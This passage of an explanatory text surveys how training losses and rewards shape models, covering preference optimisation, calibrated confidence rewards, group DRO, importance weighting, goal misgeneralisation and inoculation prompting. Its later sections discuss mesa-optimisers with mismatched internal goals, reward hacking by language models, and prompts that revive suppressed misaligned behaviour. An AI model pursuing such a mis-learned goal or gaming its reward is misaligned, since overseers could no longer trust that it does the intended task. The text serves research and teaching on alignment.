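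*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this objection against IPO as well, arguing that controlling the ratio between two answers does not keep the whole model near the reference. Azar and colleagues show that IPO has a single solution only if the compared answers cover everything the reference model can produce, and infinitely many otherwise. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a worst-case example. If the reference model only ever gives two of three possible answers, a model can minimise the IPO loss exactly while giving nearly all its probability to the third, and its reverse KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite, but no data set compares more than a tiny part of the answers such a model can write.

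A finite target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. If the reference model gives the rejected answer ten times the probability of the preferred one, IPO with $\tau = 1$ only narrows the ratio to about six. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that the IPO loss can be zero while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. With $\tau = 0.1$, the preferred answer would end up 15 times as likely as the rejected one, but the model could also move much further from the reference on every other pair.

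### Grading answers and "I don't know"

When a question has a checkable answer, engineers can train the model on a grade instead of on preferences. The grade serves as a reward, which is a loss with its sign reversed, so choosing it also means deciding which mistakes matter. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Under this rule, a guess never has a lower expected score than "I don't know", because an answer with probability $c$ of being correct has an expected score of $c$ and "I don't know" always scores 0. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10 right. The first model scores 60 with no errors, and the second scores 70 with 30 errors.

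Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score of answering is then

$$c - (1 - c)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive exactly when $c > t$. This is the hospital's threshold rule again, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1, so the guesser's score drops to 40 and the cautious model keeps its 60.

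| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, as some school examinations do. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some thresholds and a bold one under others, so only a perfect model would be best under all of them.

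"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains false statements. The paper concludes that adding special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

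That conclusion is based more on an argument about incentives than on measurements. A benchmark is an evaluation metric, so it affects a model only to the extent that developers train or select models to do well on it. The argument applies more directly to training with right-or-wrong rewards, where the score is the training objective.

### Adding confidence to the reward

A threshold has to be chosen before the question is asked. The alternative is to have the model state a confidence with each answer and let the user decide what to do with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way. Their reward, called RLCR, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence $q$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

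$$p - \big[p(1 - p) + (q - p)^2\big] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The best confidence is therefore $q = p$. With that confidence the reward is $p^2$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score would not work here, although it is also strictly proper. With $q = p$, the expected reward would be $p + p\log p + (1 - p)\log(1 - p)$, which is $-0.19$ at $p = 0.5$. A model could instead get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. This would have a higher expected reward than its best answer whenever that answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

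Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on either a set of mathematical problems or a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA examples, so that some questions had no findable answer. They tested each model on questions like those in training and on several unfamiliar data sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by expected calibration error in percentage points.

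| Training data and reward | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (compared with HotpotQA) | 39.7, error 53 | 53.3, error 40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0, error 37 | 53.9, error 46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0, error 7 | 53.9, error 24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1, error 3 | 56.2, error 21 |
| No further training (compared with mathematics) | 56.1, error 39 | 47.8, error 45 |
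| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9, error 26 | 52.5, error 49 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 72.9, error 10 | 52.5, error 33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7, error 10 | 50.9, error 25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar questions. The model trained on HotpotQA for correctness alone had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 37 points, the error it would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

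The fall in calibration error from 37 points to 3 makes the improvement look larger than it is. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 62.1% would have no calibration error and a mean squared error of 0.235. RLCR's mean squared error was 0.21. Most of the improvement therefore comes from getting the average confidence right, and a smaller part from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. RLCR's lead over a separate confidence model also depends on how that model is trained. For mathematics, a separate model trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy had a calibration error of 27 points on unfamiliar questions, close to RLCR's 25.

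### Unfamiliar and reworded prompts

The proof for RLCR shows which outputs earn the most reward, but not how the trained model behaves on questions unlike those in training. On unfamiliar data, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than no training, for both data sets. RLCR improved calibration, but errors of 21 and 25 points are still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the RLCR model gave high confidence to contradictory answers. On unfamiliar questions, its stated confidences in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

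In another version, they fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty and then used RLCR on the mathematical problems. This gave the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar questions, 18 points, but accuracy on those questions fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned.

These tests change the subject of the questions but not their wording. Damani and colleagues came closest to testing rewording when they changed the instructions. RLCR trains the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. When the researchers told the trained model to leave out the analysis, accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 62.1% to 61.7%, but calibration error rose from 3 points to 9 on HotpotQA and from 21 to 26 on unfamiliar questions. Asking the correctness-only model to write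 the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, though part of it depends on a prompt like the one used in training.

For fine-tuning on example answers, the choice of loss matters most where the material is unfamiliar to the model. Besides the puzzles, Li and colleagues tested instructions in languages with little training text, and $-\log p$ again did better than $1 - p$. They suggest checking the model's average probability on the new examples before choosing a loss, but warn that this can mislead when the model is confidently wrong. The confidences stated by a model trained with RLCR can mislead in a similar way, so a user who wants only answers above 90% confidence would first need to check them on questions from the new field.

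## What the loss leaves undetermined

Training with Damani and colleagues' reward produced stated confidences that were accurate on familiar questions and much less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Every loss has this limit, because training computes it only on the training examples, and two models with the same loss on those examples can still respond differently to other inputs.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

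D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, an epidemic forecast, each infected person infects others at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But at the epidemic's peak, 30% of the population would have the first disease, compared with 4.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early case numbers with squared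 error, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in gradient descent.

They then looked for the same problem in large networks. They trained a network many times, changing only the random seed or the way some starting weights were drawn. After checking that the copies were equally accurate on ordinary test data, they compared them on harder tests. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, for 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT. BiT is a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

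| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed in accuracy over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as much on ObjectNet, so the size of the problem depends on the test. Copies of the larger network varied less than those of ResNet-50 on pixelated images, but more on images with altered contrast. Accuracy on ordinary images showed no clear correlation with accuracy on pixelated ones, so an engineer could not have used it to choose the best copy for pixelated images.

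The effect also appeared in language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched the actual share of women in each profession, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

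In an underspecified problem, a good model may be among those with the lowest loss, but the engineer needs some other test to find it. When the training data conflict with the intended use, the wrong model has a lower loss than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite, as an example of this conflict, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have had a higher loss on the training distribution, and retraining with another seed would not have helped.

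### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

An engineer who knows which examples a model is likely to fail on can put them into the training objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Unlike adversarial training, it leaves the inputs unchanged and considers only shifts in how common each group is.

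Suppose 90 photographs belong to one group and 10 to another. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 on the first group and 2.0 on the second, while model B has 0.4 and 0.5. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 100 photographs, which is lower for A (0.29) than for B (0.41). Group DRO minimises the average loss on the worst group, which is lower for B (0.5) than for A (2.0). But a model with zero loss on every photograph minimises both objectives, so the choice between them no longer matters.

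*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens in practice. Its algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps.

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by a number that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
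3. Update the model with the gradient of the loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

Their main test was Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the smallest group was blond men. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

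| Data and training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, both objectives led to nearly perfect accuracy on the training images of every group. Changing the objective made no difference on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues describe the overall result as no improvement, but group DRO was 16.9 points ahead on Waterbirds. The group weights may have influenced which network training reached, out of the many that fit the training images almost perfectly.

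Stronger regularisation, through a larger weight penalty or early stopping, keeps the network from fitting every image, so the two objectives lead to different compromises. Ordinary training can fit waterbirds on land poorly because they make up only 1.2% of the images. With the strong penalty, its accuracy on the worst training group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. The differences of 63 and 79 points on Waterbirds overstate the benefit of group DRO, because part of each comes from regularisation making ordinary training worse. Group DRO with early stopping gained 26 points over ordinary training under standard settings.

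Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ chosen on validation data. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Under the strong penalty, the adjustment raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

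### Choosing the model instead of the objective

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, that tuning accounts for much of the advantage of group DRO. They tried every method with 50 random combinations of settings and kept the network with the best accuracy on the worst group of the validation data. They also tried ordinary training on a balanced subset, in which every group is cut to the size of the smallest. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and in CivilComments it is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five runs.

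| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Average loss, balanced subset | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On Waterbirds, ordinary training was within 2 points of group DRO. Group DRO clearly beat training on the balanced subset only on MultiNLI. Training on the subset was also several times faster because the subset left out most of the data.

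When Idrissi and colleagues chose networks by average validation accuracy instead, the mean result over the four data sets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for ordinary training and from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO. In these experiments, changing the selection metric affected the result more than changing the training objective, and ordinary training with the original metric did better than group DRO with average accuracy.

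### Why weights on the examples can wear off

Importance weighting, an older way to prepare for a change in the data, multiplies each example's loss by the frequency of such examples in future data divided by their frequency in the training data. A class that makes up 10% of the training data but 50% of future data gets a weight of 5. The weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the future loss for any model chosen without using the training examples.

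Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights in the loss can lose nearly all their effect in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 photographs of each, using weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs made the network label more images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images labelled as dogs was unrelated to the weight for most ratios. For the average test image, 82% of the networks with different weights agreed on the label, about the same as among networks that differed only in random seed (78%). The two figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds before comparing the weights.

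The maximum-margin result for linear models, which inspired the experiment, suggests why. At large margins, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-m}$, and

$$256\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 5.5)}$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. That matters when the margin is 5 but hardly at all when it is 500. Suppose the clinic counts each of its ill patients 256 times. The table shows where the boundary has to be to minimise the cross-entropy for a given slope $w$.

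| Slope $w$ | Boundary without weights | Boundary with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Both boundaries approach 0.5 as the slope grows, but the slope grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the weights lose their effect slowly. The same may be true of large networks. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT with the most extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle, but engineers usually stop after three or four. Weights can therefore still affect models trained for a normal length of time.

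A penalty on the squares of the model's weights restored some of the effect of importance weighting, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, since it changes which examples lie closest to the boundary. The small replication *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of the importance weights fades during training.

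### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem lies in the shape of cross-entropy, not in the size of the networks. If a loss falls like $1/m^\alpha$ at large margins, doubling every margin divides every example's loss by the same factor, so the ratio between a weighted and an unweighted example does not change. They proved that on separable data, gradient descent on a linear model then converges to the direction that minimises

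$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

where $v_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $m_i$ its margin, with the overall size of the parameters held fixed. For the clinic and $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 256 on the ill patients moves the final boundary from 0.53 to 0.08, and further training does not undo this.

They tested the loss on cats and dogs with ten times as many cats in training, and on a small subset of CelebA. With weights, it beat cross-entropy on both, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. They got the best results by raising the usual weights to a power to exaggerate them. However, early stopping also helped cross-entropy, and a different correction to cross-entropy did 2% better on the cats and dogs after extensive tuning, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The experiments show that the choice of loss can restore the effect of weighting, but not that this loss is the best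 way to handle unbalanced data.

Giving some examples more weight in a squared-error loss can leave the final model unchanged. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models with more parameters than examples. With squared error, each update to the parameters is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable through such updates fits every label exactly. The example weights affect the path training takes to those parameters, but not the parameters themselves. When the training data was five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same model.

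Zhai and colleagues extended the proof to very wide networks and to example weights that change during training, provided that each weight settles at a positive value. They also proved that regularisation does not help unless it substantially worsens the fit to the training data, which agrees with the results on CelebA. The proof assumes unlimited training, so it does not rule out benefits from stopping early.

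### An agent that ignores the coin

The models in the examples so far differed in how often they were right. A trained system can also act competently and consistently towards an outcome its designers did not intend.

The video game CoinRun provides a simple example. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of ability, in which the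 agent dies or gets stuck.

The reward was correctly specified, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else. But in training, an agent that ran to the end of the level earned the same reward as one that looked for the coin. The training levels therefore provided no basis for preferring either rule, just as the early case numbers provided no basis for distinguishing the two diseases.

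The failure is hard to measure because an agent running right often touches the coin by accident. An agent trained in the standard way collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the higher figure may not mean that it had learned to look for coins.

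More varied training levels reduce the problem without any change to the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the trained agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. This worked because somebody had identified the coin's position as the ambiguity, and ambiguities that nobody has noticed are much harder to remove.

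### Training objective and learned goal

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that such a mismatch could be more serious in advanced systems. They distinguish between what a system is optimised for and what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. Training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not normally search for anything when it labels a photograph. A more capable network might search through possible actions and compare them by some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimiser.

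The concern arises because gradient descent selects a network's parameters according to its outputs on the training data. An internal objective that produces the right outputs on that data can survive training even if it differs from the training objective elsewhere. The network could then apply all its abilities to the wrong objective when conditions change, as the CoinRun agent did with its skill at avoiding obstacles.

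One objection is that the argument assumes networks learn to search using an internal objective, which CoinRun does not show, because an agent with a fixed habit of moving right would behave the same way. Hubinger and colleagues leave open when training produces networks that search like this. Still, the CoinRun result shows that a mismatch does not require internal search. The assumption matters more for how far a system could go in pursuing the wrong outcome under new conditions.

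*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises a different objection, raised by Alex Turner. A common plan is to write a loss that captures what people want and then make minimising it the system's only goal. Turner argues that both steps add needless difficulties or assumptions. On this view, a loss is a tool for shaping a system and need not describe the goal the system should end up with. A teacher's marks, for example, can make pupils better at mathematics without defining mathematics. But an engineer who gives up the plan still needs some way to predict which behaviour a given loss will produce.

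Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, an agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, receives a reward $R$, and training updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability of the action. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward sets the size of the update, but it is not an input to the agent unless an engineer adds it. In CoinRun, collecting the coin reinforced every move that led to it, including all the moves to the right. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to represent the reward or to value it.

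Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. His example is an agent that would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. He argues that training does not produce such agents by default.

Some agents, however, plan by computing the reward that each action would bring, so reward is their target by design. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to methods such as REINFORCE that don't plan with a model of their environment. Critics also point to reward hacking, in which a language model gets a high score without doing the task. This objection is serious because Turner's definition of a reward optimiser concerns choices, not inner representations. A model that reliably made such choices would meet the definition even if it had only picked up habits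 that training had rewarded. How often training produces such models is an empirical question that can't be answered from the update formula.

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "goal" in two ways. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success it learns from. It points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while people act and learn at the same time. A reward or loss is always a measure of success during training. Whether it also becomes something the trained system tries to achieve depends on the data, the training method and what the system learns.

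### Same answers, different training prompts

Fine-tuning experiments show that what a language model learns can change even when the loss and the target answers stay the same. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on target answers that were in Spanish and in all capitals. One training run added an instruction that accounted for the Spanish, and another added one that accounted for the capitals. The researchers then tested the models without the added instructions.

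They measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten short responses that each showed only one of the traits. When the training prompts accounted for the Spanish, the model came to give capitalised English responses a probability close to 1, while the probability of Spanish responses in ordinary letters soon stopped rising. The model had learned to write in capitals by default but had mostly not learned to write in Spanish.

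The slope of cross-entropy may explain this. Its size is $1 - p$ when the correct token has probability $p$. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.95 after an instruction to write in Spanish. The slope falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to make Spanish more likely in general. The instruction does not make the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn them. Both runs use the same loss function, but its value on each example differs because the prompt is part of the input.

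Researchers hope to use this method to train a model on useful data without teaching it an unwanted trait that the data also carries. Work from 2026 suggests that prompts can often still elicit the trait. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculates a model with an invented token during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. It then measures misaligned behaviour under the default prompt and under prompts that contain a related word.

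| Word in the prompt | Familiar evaluation | Unfamiliar evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The word "quarantine" more than doubled the misalignment in both evaluations. Even a prompt that negated the inoculation instruction often brought the behaviour back, though the strength of the effect varied widely between random seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly if it puts the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the effect better than the prompt's wording did, but the evidence is correlational and covers two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two behaviours.

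Two other methods are meant to reduce this leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes the inoculation prompt with prompts that should not trigger the trait, including negated versions of the instruction. In tests on six setups, leaving out the negated versions increased leakage, while the effect of leaving out neutral prompts was uncertain. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small add-on to the network that produces the unwanted trait. The engineer attaches it during training and removes it before use. Across nine setups, this suppressed the trait better on average than inoculation prompting and greatly weakened the unexpected triggers, but the confidence intervals were wide. Unlike inoculation prompting, it also works for traits that no prompt can bring out, such as new abilities.
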